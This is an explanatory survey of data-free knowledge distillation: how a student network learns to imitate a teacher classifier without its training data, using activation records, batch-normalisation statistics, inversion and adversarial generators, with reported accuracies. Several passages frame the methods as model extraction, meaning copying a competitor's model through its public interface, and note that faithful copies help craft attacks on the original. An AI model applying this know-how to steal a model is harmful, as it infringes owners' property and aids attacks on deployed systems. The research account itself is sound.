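# Copying an AI model without its training data

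## Distillation and what "data-free" means

Knowledge distillation is a method of training one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Engineers developed it because a large network, or an average over several networks, may perform well but cost too much to serve to many users, so they train a small network to imitate it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. In that form, the student usually learns from the same images or recordings as the teacher. In data-free distillation, the student never trains on them, so its builders have to find other inputs.

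This situation is common because models circulate more freely than datasets do. *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2019) gives four reasons why datasets stay unreleased: privacy, property, size and transience. Facebook trained its face-recognition network DeepFace on four million confidential user images. Google built its Neural Machine Translation system on internal datasets that count as intellectual property. JFT-300, an image collection, is hard to distribute because it has 300 million pictures in more than 18,000 classes. Transience affects programs that learned by trial and error, because they learned from observations of an environment that may no longer exist. Micaelli and Storkey also argue that substituting similar public data often fails, since unreleased data, such as medical data, tends to be hard to imitate.

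### A network as a function

A trained network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers, using weights fixed by training. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, takes a 28-by-28-pixel picture as 784 brightness values and returns ten values, one per digit. Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a model's knowledge as this "learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", separate from any particular set of weights. On this view, a student network with fewer layers and half the weights can hold much the same knowledge if it computes nearly the same function.

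Ordinary training needs inputs paired with their true labels. In distillation, the teacher's output replaces the true label. The experimenter gives the teacher an input, records its output, and adjusts the student's weights so that the student's output on that input moves closer to the teacher's. The input doesn't need a true label, and it may not show anything recognizable. If the teacher gives a grey smear a 60 per cent chance of being an 8, the student is trained to do the same.

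True labels help a little where they exist. Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a small term that rewards the correct answer, because a small student cannot match the teacher exactly and does better when its errors lean toward the correct answer. Without real data, that term disappears. *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (Binici, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the teacher's outputs then guide the student. The difficulty becomes choosing inputs for which those outputs are informative.

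### The loss and the temperature

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, the sum runs over all classes, and T is the temperature, a positive number that is normally 1. The student then trains to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities t and its own probabilities s, averaged over the inputs:

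KL(t ‖ s) = Σᵢ tᵢ · ln(tᵢ / sᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two models give every class the same probability. It grows when the student gives a low probability to a class to which the teacher gives a high one. Both models use the same raised temperature during training, and the finished student uses a temperature of 1.

Suppose the teacher's logits for a photograph are 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "lorry". At temperature 1 these become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. At temperature 4 they become about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The order of the classes stays the same, but "dog" and "lorry" now have more weight in the loss.

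Suppose a faulty student swaps the teacher's last two logits, giving 6 for cat, 1 for dog and 4 for lorry. The KL divergence is about 0.34 at temperature 1 and 0.13 at temperature 4. Softening shrinks the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the softened loss by T² when they combine it with a loss on true labels. This raises the second figure to about 2.0, six times the first. Hard labels would not reveal the fault, because both models answer "cat".

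So the student can learn from the softened values which wrong answers are nearly right. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network that sees a picture of a BMW will hardly ever answer "garbage truck", but it is far likelier to give that answer than "carrot". Similarly, one handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 may get the reverse. The ratio between the two probabilities shows whether a 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7. At temperature 1, these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training.

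Matching the student's logits directly to the teacher's is equivalent to distillation at a very high temperature. For each input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit zᵢ for class i is (sᵢ − tᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is roughly 1 + z/T. If the logits for each input also average zero, the gradient reduces to (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·T²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes. Up to a constant, this is the gradient of the squared difference between the two sets of logits. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) trains its students by matching logits. But when Hinton and colleagues cut their student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones, probably because such a small network does better to ignore the very negative logits.

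Their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, show how much a network can learn from soft labels. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was trained on the large network's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias (a learned offset) for the class "3" was far too low. After they raised that bias, the network classified 98.6 per cent of the threes correctly.

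The student learned about 3s from the teacher's outputs on other digits, which makes data-free distillation look plausible. But those digits were real images from the teacher's training set, and Hinton and colleagues chose the size of the correction by looking at test performance, which a copier with no data could not have done. When the student trained on only 7s and 8s, its error rate was 47.3 per cent, or 13.2 per cent after a similar correction.

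### Levels of access

What a copier can do depends on how much of the teacher is visible.

| Level | What the copier has | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Activation records | The weights, plus stored summaries of the teacher's activations on its training data | Searching for inputs that reproduce the recorded activations |
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | The model itself | Computing every activation, and how each output changes with each input value |
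| Soft labels | Probabilities or logits for any input sent | Training with the KL loss or on the logits |
| Hard labels | The top answer only | Training on single answers, with no direct information on how classes relate |
| Text | What a language model writes in reply | Training a student on the replies |

Anyone with the weights already has a copy of the model, so distillation at the upper two levels is mostly used to make a smaller one. From soft labels downwards, it can also be used to copy a model that the owner never handed over, which is called model extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides the numerical outputs more finely: the label alone, the label with its confidence score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free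 Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a student given only the label loses the relations between classes that make distillation work so well.

Researchers use the term "black-box" inconsistently. Mukherjee and colleagues apply it to a teacher that returns logits, while Vo and colleagues apply it to one that returns only its top answer. Mukherjee and colleagues also classify Micaelli and Storkey's method as black-box, although it trains its generator with gradients that pass through the teacher. Accuracy figures for "black-box" methods may therefore depend on quite different amounts of information from the teacher.

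### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be scored on accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the student's top answer is correct, while fidelity is the share on which it matches the teacher's top answer, right or wrong. The two goals conflict when the teacher makes mistakes, because a faithful copy repeats mistakes that an accurate one would correct. A thief who wants to run a competing service cares about accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues note that fidelity matters more to someone who wants to use the copy to prepare attacks on the teacher, because inputs that fool a close copy are more likely to fool the teacher as well.

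High fidelity is hard to reach even with real data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled networks into students of the same design, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. On MNIST, with enough images, student and teacher agreed on over 99 per cent of test inputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-20 network and its copy agreed on only about 77 per cent. The best agreement on that dataset was about 86 per cent, with a group of five larger networks as the teacher and heavily altered training images.

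More data was not the main remedy, because the CIFAR-100 student disagreed with its teacher even on the inputs it had trained on. Agreement there was 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data and 83 per cent after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of 37.5 per cent teacher weights and 62.5 per cent random weights, it reached nearly full agreement. A perfect solution existed, but training from a random start did not find it. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar limit on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where a copier with the teacher's exact training set reached only about 93.4 per cent fidelity on test images and about 60 per cent on random noise. A data-free student that agrees with its teacher nine times in ten may therefore have lost little by not having the original data.

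Fidelity figures can also overstate how closely a student copies its teacher. If one model is right 95 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent, they must agree on at least 70 per cent of inputs, even if neither was trained on the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with a second student that had learned from an unrelated teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did. Few data-free papers run this control, and without it a high agreement figure may show little more than that both models are accurate.

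Accuracy tends to rise with fidelity only in some settings, so neither measure can substitute for the other. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation on small datasets, though agreement never reached 100 per cent. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

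### What "data-free" experiments still assume

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, define data-free distillation as training a compressed model from the knowledge in a trained one, without access to the original training data. They add that the substitute inputs need not look like the originals. Some authors reserve the term for work that uses only synthetic inputs. Under either definition, the experimenter usually knows a lot about the missing data.

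Most data-free methods assume that the copier knows the teacher's input format. *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019) explicitly assumes that the copier sends images of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, receives class probabilities in return, and knows the network architecture. The size and range of inputs are easy to guess for images but not for tables of numbers, as Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues observe in *First to Possess His Statistics* (2021). For example, body height and blood pressure have different ranges, and a copier who does not know how the teacher rescales them may send inputs far from anything the teacher was built for. Most methods also assume that the copier knows the number of classes. This is a milder assumption, since a copier can often discover the classes by sending queries and looking at the answers.

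A method called "data-free" may also use statistics of the training set. In *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017) started their synthetic inputs as noise with the mean and variance of the real pixels (0.15 and 0.1 for MNIST, 0.44 and 0.29 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces). They disclosed this and proposed that developers publish such statistics with their models. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this dependence by rescaling with the mean and spread of their own synthetic images.

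The most serious assumption is that real data is available for tuning and selection. Binici and colleagues found that many papers check the student against real validation images throughout training and report its best accuracy. For one earlier method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy peaked at the eighth of 100 rounds and then declined. A copier without real images would not know to stop there. The choice of teacher adds to the risk. In *Teacher as a Lenient Expert*, Shin and Choi (2024) showed that existing methods sometimes fail catastrophically even with a well-trained teacher, and without validation data the failure could go unnoticed.

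Micaelli and Storkey handled this better than most. They chose rough settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them unchanged on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where the student reached 94.06 per cent accuracy, against 95.88 per cent for distillation with the full real dataset. They report that tuning on SVHN itself would have closed the gap. The SVHN figure is the fairer estimate of how their method performs with no real data from the task to tune on, since the CIFAR-10 figure had some help from real data.

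*Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls the purely data-free setting "not really practical" for compression, because anyone who distils a large model usually has data to validate it and could train on a few of those images too. That seems right for a company shrinking its own model, but less convincing for someone who has downloaded a medical classifier without any patient records, or who is copying a competitor's model through its public interface.

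## Rebuilding training inputs from records of the teacher's activations

Someone who has a teacher's weights can use its activations and gradients to search for useful inputs instead of guessing them. The search starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until the teacher's activations resemble the ones it produced on its training data. This requires some description of those original activations, and much of the research since 2017 has tried to find one.

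### A record that the owner publishes

In the method of Lopes and colleagues, the owner trains the teacher, measures its layers' activations on the training data, and releases a summary of them, the activation record, along with the weights. Someone who has the teacher and the record but not the data then gives the teacher a batch of Gaussian noise. They compare the resulting activations with the record and calculate how each pixel would have to change to reduce the difference. They change the pixels slightly and repeat, keeping the weights fixed. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the finished images.

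If φ(x) stands for the teacher's activations on an input x, and φ₀ for target activations taken from the record, the search is for

x* = argminₓ ℓ(φ(x), φ₀)

where ℓ measures the mismatch. Earlier work had used a similar procedure to recover a single image from its own activations. Lopes and colleagues had only summaries of many images, so their results depended heavily on how much the summary kept.

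The smallest record covers only the top layer. It holds the average of each logit over the training set, after division by a temperature of 8, and the covariances, which describe how the logits rise and fall together. The copier draws random logits with these averages and covariances, sets the negative ones to zero, and searches for an image that produces them. But many images produce the same logits, and nothing steers the search towards the ones that resemble the training data.

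The all-layer record therefore keeps the same statistics for every layer. The mismatch is summed over layers, with each layer's squared error divided by its number of neurons so that large layers don't dominate. Because the record describes each layer separately, it loses information about which neurons in one layer work together with which neurons in the next. Lopes and colleagues tried to keep some of this information by switching off the same random neurons throughout the reconstruction of a batch, which forces the others to compensate. The rebuilt digits looked more like real ones, but the student's accuracy fell slightly, from 76.38 to 76.23 per cent.

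Spectral records keep much more information. To make them, the owner treats the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, and the activations of the whole network as a signal on that graph. Any such signal is a sum of basic patterns that depend only on the connections. The owner records how strongly each pattern is present but keeps only the largest values, much as image compression does. Keeping 10 per cent of these values was enough to reconstruct the activations well. A second version works on each pair of neighbouring layers separately, which takes less computation but more storage.

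In the tests, each student was roughly half the size of its teacher. The teachers' accuracies were 96.95 per cent for the fully connected MNIST network, 98.91 per cent for the convolutional one, and 80.82 per cent for the CelebA network.

| How the student trained | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, true labels | 95.70% | 98.65% | 81.59% |
| Real images, ordinary distillation | 95.74% | 98.91% | 69.53% |
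| Top-layer record | 68.75% | 77.30% | 54.12% |
| All-layer record | 76.38% | 85.61% | not run |
| Spectral record, whole network | 89.41% | 90.28% | 77.56% |
| Spectral record, pairs of layers | 91.24% | 92.47% | 76.94% |

On MNIST, the student's accuracy rises as the record becomes more detailed. Even with the best record, the fully connected student made about twice as many errors as it did with real data, and the convolutional student made about seven times as many. MNIST is also a very easy dataset, on which small networks get nearly everything right.

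The CelebA task was to recognise one facial attribute. Lopes and colleagues chose the attribute that divides the faces most evenly, so guessing is right about half the time. They left out the all-layer record because the number of covariances grows too quickly in large convolutional layers. A layer with 1,200 units has about 720,000 distinct variances and covariances, and one with 100,000 has about five billion.

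The best data-free student beat ordinary distillation by eight points. A weak distillation baseline is a likelier explanation than images rebuilt from a summary of the photographs being better training material than the photographs themselves. The same student reached 81.59 per cent when it trained on the same photographs with true labels, so neither the photographs nor the student's design was at fault. With only two classes, a soft label contains a single free number, so distillation has little to add, but this doesn't explain why it scored twelve points lower than training on true labels. That 81.59 per cent is the better benchmark for the data-free student, which reached 77.56 per cent, four points lower.

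All of this depends on the owner publishing the record, because nobody else has the training data needed to compute it. The owner would also have to publish the pixel statistics used to generate the starting noise. An owner who wants other people to compress a model for use on phones might well do this, since the statistics are easy to collect during training, but one who doesn't want the model copied has no reason to.

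### Using the weights alone

In *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks* (2019), Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues objected that activation records are made from the training data, so a method that relies on them is not completely data-free. Their own method uses only the teacher's weights, and starts by working out from them which classes the teacher treats as similar.

The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class. The logit of class k is high when the activations entering the layer line up with that class's weights, wₖ, so the weights act as a template for the class. The similarity between two classes is the cosine of the angle between their templates:

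C(i, j) = wᵢ · wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Nayak and colleagues rescale each row of this table to run from 0 to 1 and use it to draw realistic soft labels from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the row for "cat" has 1 for cat, 0.6 for dog, 0.1 for bird and almost 0 for lorry. The soft labels drawn for "cat" will then average 59 per cent cat, 35 per cent dog and 6 per cent bird. A scaling factor sets how widely individual draws scatter around these averages. When it is very small, nearly every draw puts all its probability on one class.

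For each soft label, the copier starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the teacher's output, at temperature 20, matches the label. Nayak and colleagues call the resulting images data impressions. Most look nothing like the original images, although a few show the outline of a bird or a car. The student trains on them with the usual rotations, shifts and flips.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student, real data | Student, data impressions |
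|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.34% | 99.25% | 98.77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.84% | 89.66% | 79.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.03% | 80.08% | 69.56% |

On MNIST this method easily beat the best result from activation records, 92.47 per cent for the same two network designs, although it had less information. The varied soft labels were important to this result. When Nayak and colleagues instead searched for images that the teacher would assign entirely to one class, the students did much worse on all three datasets. Such images show the student little about where the teacher's boundaries between classes lie. But on both of the harder datasets, the method scored ten points below ordinary distillation, so Nayak and colleagues are generous in describing the Fashion-MNIST result as close to it.

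Their objection to activation records is also weaker than it looks, since a teacher's weights come from the training data too. The practical question is whether the copier must ask the owner for something that wouldn't normally come with the model. The CIFAR-10 teacher in these experiments had batch-normalisation layers, which store useful statistics of the training activations within the model itself, but the method didn't use them.

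### Batch normalisation as a ready-made record

Batch normalisation keeps activations within a steady range while a network trains on batches of images. For each channel (the output of one feature detector across the whole image), the layer subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A finished network may have to classify one image at a time, with no batch to average over, so the layer keeps running averages of the means and variances during training and uses those later. The network can't work without these averages, and they are stored in the same file as the weights. Anyone who downloads the network therefore also gets a small activation record, with one mean and one variance per channel and no covariances.

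Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used these statistics in a method called DeepInversion. They optimise a batch of noise images x̂, each with a chosen label y, to minimise

L(x̂) = CE(p_T(x̂), y) + α₁ · TV(x̂) + α₂ · ‖x̂‖₂ + α₃ · R_feature(x̂) + α₄ · R_compete(x̂)

where p_T gives the teacher's probabilities and the α's are fixed weights.

The first term is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and the chosen label. It is small when the teacher gives the label "cat" a high probability on an image that is supposed to become a cat.

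The next two terms depend only on the pixels. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images, while ‖x̂‖₂ discourages extreme pixel values. Together with the first term, they make up the loss of DeepDream, an earlier technique for generating images from a trained network.

The fourth term is the new one:

R_feature(x̂) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − mₗ‖₂ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − vₗ‖₂

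For each layer l, μₗ and σ²ₗ are the channel means and variances over the synthetic batch, and mₗ and vₗ are the stored ones. If a channel averaged 0.4 on the training images but averages 2.1 on the synthetic batch, minimising this term changes the pixels to lower that average. The statistics are computed over the whole batch, so individual images don't have to match them.

The last term appears only in a second version, Adaptive DeepInversion. It is 1 − JS(p_T, p_S), where p_S is the half-trained student's output probabilities. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the two models' KL divergences from their average distribution. Minimising the term pushes the search towards images on which the two models disagree, an idea that other methods use to train generators. The student keeps changing, so the method has to keep producing new images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Yin and colleagues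 made a new batch after every 50 training steps and added it to the existing ones.

They tested the terms by adding them one at a time. Each student started from random weights.

| Loss for the images | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| With the pixel terms | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| With stored statistics | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
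| With disagreement | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| Teacher | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10 per cent accuracy, so the students learned almost nothing from images made only to match the teacher's label. The stored statistics account for most of the improvement, 61 points for the ResNet pair. Disagreement adds another two points for that pair and more than six for the VGG teacher.

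These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for a real copier, because Yin and colleagues chose the weights of the terms by searching for the highest student accuracy, which is hard to measure without real images. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepInversion at 89.69 per cent for the same pair of designs, below both of the original figures.

The more impressive test used ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Yin and colleagues made 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 that scored 77.26 per cent, and used them to train a new network of the same design. After 250 passes through the images, with a technique that blends pairs of them, the new network reached 73.8 per cent, three and a half points below its teacher. With 90 passes and no blending, it reached 68.0 per cent. A student trained on 215,000 real ImageNet pictures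 reached 76.1 per cent in the same number of passes, and one trained on real photographs from another collection also did better. No student trained on real images had the 250 passes with blending, so the gap of three and a half points understates the accuracy lost by not having the original data.

The pictures show recognisable objects, such as volcanoes and cheeseburgers, and other networks recognise them too. ResNet-18 gave the intended label to 94.4 per cent of the images made from a ResNet-50, and VGG-11 to 80.1 per cent. The figures for DeepDream's images were 28.0 and 6.7 per cent. The stored statistics therefore seem to lead the search to features that ImageNet networks share, rather than patterns that affect only one of them. The backgrounds are much simpler than in photographs, mostly plain green for grass or blue for sea. Yin and colleagues suggest that the teacher retains little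 about parts of a scene that don't help it to classify, in which case a student can learn little about those parts from the rebuilt images.

Making 215,000 pictures at full resolution took 2,800 hours on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), or about 47 seconds each. Yin and colleagues cut this to 260 hours by doing most of the optimisation at half the width and height and then enlarging the images. At that rate, the set of 140,000 would take about 170 GPU-hours. They also improved the students by using the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's colour channels to limit the pixel values. As with the published activation records, this means the copier knows some pixel statistics of the training set, but the copier doesn't have to ask for these, because released networks usually include them so that users can prepare their own images.

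Synthetic images substitute for real data better when the copier keeps more of the teacher. Yin and colleagues removed a fifth of the filters from a ResNet-50, which cut its accuracy to 16.6 per cent. Retraining it on images from the adaptive version raised accuracy to 73.3 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for 100,000 real pictures. When they removed half of the filters, retraining reached 60.7 per cent with the synthetic images and 69.8 per cent with the real ones.

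### Networks that store no statistics

DeepInversion works only on networks with batch normalisation, and many newer networks have none. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, use layer normalisation instead, which rescales the activations of each image using that image alone. Layer normalisation works the same way in training and in use, so it needs no running averages and the model file contains none. Without them, there is nothing to compare the synthetic images with in the R_feature term.

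One remedy is to compute the statistics while the real data is still available. *InvCoSS* (2025) does this for continual learning, in which a model learns from one dataset after another, here medical ones, and must not forget the earlier ones. After training on each dataset, the system runs the whole set through the model once more and saves the mean and variance of the activations in every transformer block. A generator later has to produce images with the same statistics. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) also computes and stores layer statistics from real data when the model is a transformer. It rebuilds images by first finding an input to the last layer that gives the desired output, then an input to the layer below that produces this one, and so on down to the pixels. A few steps through the full model then correct the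 accumulated errors.

Both methods return to the 2017 approach of using activation records. This is reasonable in continual learning, where the same organisation trains the model, saves the statistics and later loses access to the data. It doesn't help someone who has downloaded a transformer that came without such a record.

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Model Inversion*, drop the missing term and keep the label term and a smoothness term. Their main concern is speed. They noticed that most of an inverted image is noisy background that hardly affects the label, so at four points early in the search they discard the 30 per cent of remaining patches that least affect the classification. This leaves about a quarter of the patches and makes the search run 2.6 to 3.8 times as fast.

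With DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, as both teacher and student, Hu and colleagues report that the student reached 90.08 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on these partial images and 69.51 per cent when trained on complete ones. The teacher scored 90.23 per cent. They conclude that backgrounds harm the student's training, partly because the search also recreates accidental links between objects and backgrounds, such as a garden behind every sunflower. But the student's training on complete images had failed to converge in the CIFAR-10 test. On CIFAR-100, partial and complete images gave nearly the same accuracy for both sizes of transformer (70.48 and 70.32 per cent for the smaller, 74.53 and 74.88 for the larger).

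Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, dispute the idea that some patches are useless. They ran the same kind of search but varied which patches it kept. Students reached 92.52 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the search kept the most influential patches, 92.75 per cent when it kept the least influential, and 92.74 per cent when it kept random ones. Given enough steps, almost any patch comes to contain material related to the label. Heo and Choi therefore divide each search into stages. At the end of each stage they save the most influential patches as a partial image and continue with the rest, so one search yields several images. This is up to ten times as fast as working on complete images, and up to twice as fast as discarding patches. The speed matters because inverting 128 images from DeiT-Base, a larger transformer, otherwise takes about an hour on one high-end GPU. For small students,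 however, complete images work clearly better than the sparsest ones.

The students in both studies had already trained on ImageNet and could recognise a wide range of visual features before the copying began, so neither result shows that a student can learn from a transformer without any real images. Hu and colleagues trained only the student's last layer on the synthetic images, which meant learning to sort existing features into ten or a hundred classes. That is a much easier task than DeepInversion's students faced, and the accuracies can't be compared.

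### What the stored statistics contribute

He and colleagues asked why batch-normalisation statistics help. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-34 while matching the statistics of only one block of layers at a time. They did the same with a vision transformer, computing the statistics it lacked from the 50,000 real training images. Matching an early block was hardly better than matching nothing, while matching only the deepest block worked nearly as well as matching all of them.

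They also plotted the statistics of individual real images. The classes overlapped completely in the early layers, which respond to textures and edges, but each class formed its own cluster in the deepest layers. So the stored statistics seem to help mainly because those from the deep layers describe how the teacher represents each class, and any replacement for them would have to supply that kind of information.

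UniDFKD supplies it in two ways, the first of which is language. DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, writes 200 short image captions for each class from the class name alone. A second model turns each caption into a list of numbers, and removing outliers leaves about a hundred lists per class. The generator (a network that produces the synthetic images) receives one of these lists at every stage of its work, to steer it toward varied examples of the class.

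The second concerns where objects appear in the image. He and colleagues map how much each part of an image contributes to each class by multiplying the features of each region by the last-layer weights. Because the object in an ordinary photograph tends to be near the middle, they add a loss term that pulls the average map of a batch towards a bell-shaped hill near the centre. When they reversed the hill to push the evidence towards the edges, average accuracy over three pairs of networks fell from 94.3 to 90.7 per cent. During distillation, another term trains the student to reproduce the teacher's map for each image as well as its probabilities.

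All students in their comparison started from random weights. The last column gives the same student trained on real images with true labels.

| Dataset | Teacher and student family | DeepInversion | UniDFKD | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 89.69% | 95.33% | 95.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt | 69.84% | 94.47% | 97.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 53.34% | 93.91% | 94.01% |
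| CIFAR-10 | Swin transformer | 59.62% | 91.75% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet | 55.98% | 83.08% | 84.72% |
| ImageNet-100 | ConvNeXt | 19.36% | 83.40% | 86.27% |
| ImageNet-100 | Vision transformer | 3.60% | 71.16% | 83.20% |
| ImageNet-100 | Swin transformer | 3.28% | 71.00% | 88.30% |

When the teacher was a transformer, which has no stored statistics, students trained with the older DeepInversion were barely better than guessing on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. UniDFKD recovers most of the lost accuracy, but its transformer students remain 12 and 17 points behind students trained on real data. For ResNets, UniDFKD still uses the batch-normalisation statistics, and its advantage is smaller. NAYER, an earlier method that also uses class names, reached 95.21 per cent with the ResNet pair on CIFAR-10, almost the same as UniDFKD, and 78.60 per cent on ImageNet-100,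 about four and a half points less. UniDFKD is also faster than DeepInversion, taking 3.4 hours instead of 37 to copy the vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

The method may not count as data-free, because it uses language models whose training data includes descriptions of almost everything in these datasets. For He and colleagues, outside help is acceptable as long as it can't produce images of the classes by itself, which rules out image generators but allows captions. Their tests partly support this position. The vision transformer's student on CIFAR-10 reached 92.69 per cent without any captions, only 1.2 points lower than with them. A text model that had never trained on images worked just as well as one that had. Still, the method needs meaningful class names, and a downloaded model may label its outputs only with numbers.

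Other reservations concern the evidence. He and colleagues report each student's best accuracy on real validation images, which makes data-free results look better than a copier could achieve. They also consider it impractical to synthesise a full-size training set for the complete ImageNet, and tested only small ones. With a synthetic set of roughly 60,000 images, 5 per cent of the original's size, a student trained from a vision transformer reached 36.32 per cent accuracy, about twice that of NAYER's student. DeepInversion achieved twice the 36.32 per cent in 2019 with a ResNet-50 teacher, though it used more images and a larger student of the same design as the teacher.

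The method is also limited by its assumption that objects lie near the centre, which He and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for cluttered scenes, tissue slides, satellite pictures or industrial inspection. A copier is especially likely to need a data-free method for tissue slides, because owners often have to keep medical data private. The hill could be replaced by a flat surface or by a shape estimated from the teacher's own maps, but the published tests cover only everyday objects and animals.

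## Generators trained to find where student and teacher disagree

In DeepInversion, disagreement between the two models was an optional addition to the stored statistics. In the same year, Micaelli and Storkey based a whole method on disagreement, called adversarial belief matching. They train a generator to produce inputs on which the student's probabilities are far from the teacher's, and train the student on those inputs as they are generated. They don't try to rebuild the training data or search for each image separately.

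### The adversarial loop

On CIFAR-10, one round of the method goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors z, each with 100 numbers.
2. Turn them into images x = G(z) with the generator, a small network with three convolutional layers. Compute KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)), the divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and take one gradient step on the generator's weights to increase it.
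3. Hold the images fixed and take ten gradient steps on the student's weights to reduce the same divergence.
4. Start again with new random vectors, 80,000 times in all, while gradually lowering the learning rate.

The ten steps give the student time to match the teacher on the current images, so the generator has to find different images to increase the divergence again. Micaelli and Storkey illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem in which they move individual points instead of training a generator. The points mostly move along the boundaries between classes, where a partly trained student is most likely to be wrong. Once the two models' boundaries match there, some points move away and reach isolated regions that the student had missed.

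Micaelli and Storkey put the teacher first in the divergence (the forward KL divergence), so the loss is large wherever the student gives a very low probability to a class that the teacher gives a high one. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the student gives it 0.001, the loss is ln 1000, or about 6.9. If the student spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the loss is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever the image. Training therefore pushes the student to spread its probability over more classes on unfamiliar images, which makes it harder for the generator to produce a very large loss. On generated images, the teacher gave its top class an average probability of about 0.8, while the student gave its own top class about 0.3. Accuracy dropped significantly when Micaelli and Storkey swapped the two models in the formula or used the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

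The generator's step also explains why this method needs the teacher's weights. To change the generator, the copier must know how the divergence responds to each pixel:

∂KL/∂x = Σᵢ ln(tᵢ / sᵢ) · ∂tᵢ/∂x − Σᵢ (tᵢ / sᵢ) · ∂sᵢ/∂x

The terms ∂sᵢ/∂x come from the student, which the copier owns. The terms ∂tᵢ/∂x describe how the teacher's probabilities change with each pixel, and computing them exactly requires passing gradients back through the teacher. The student's ten steps need only the teacher's output probabilities, so a copier without the weights can run those steps unchanged but needs a substitute for ∂tᵢ/∂x to train the generator. Micaelli and Storkey also use the weights to train the student to reproduce the teacher's maps of where in the image its layers respond most strongly, which adds about two points of accuracy.

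### How close the copies came

In the main test, the teacher was WRN-40-2, an image network with 2.2 million weights, and the student was WRN-16-1, which has about 0.2 million. The teacher scored 94.73 per cent on CIFAR-10. The student reached 83.69 per cent with no data, and 85.91 per cent after further training on 100 real images per class. A WRN-16-1 trained on all 50,000 real images with true labels reached 91.04 per cent.

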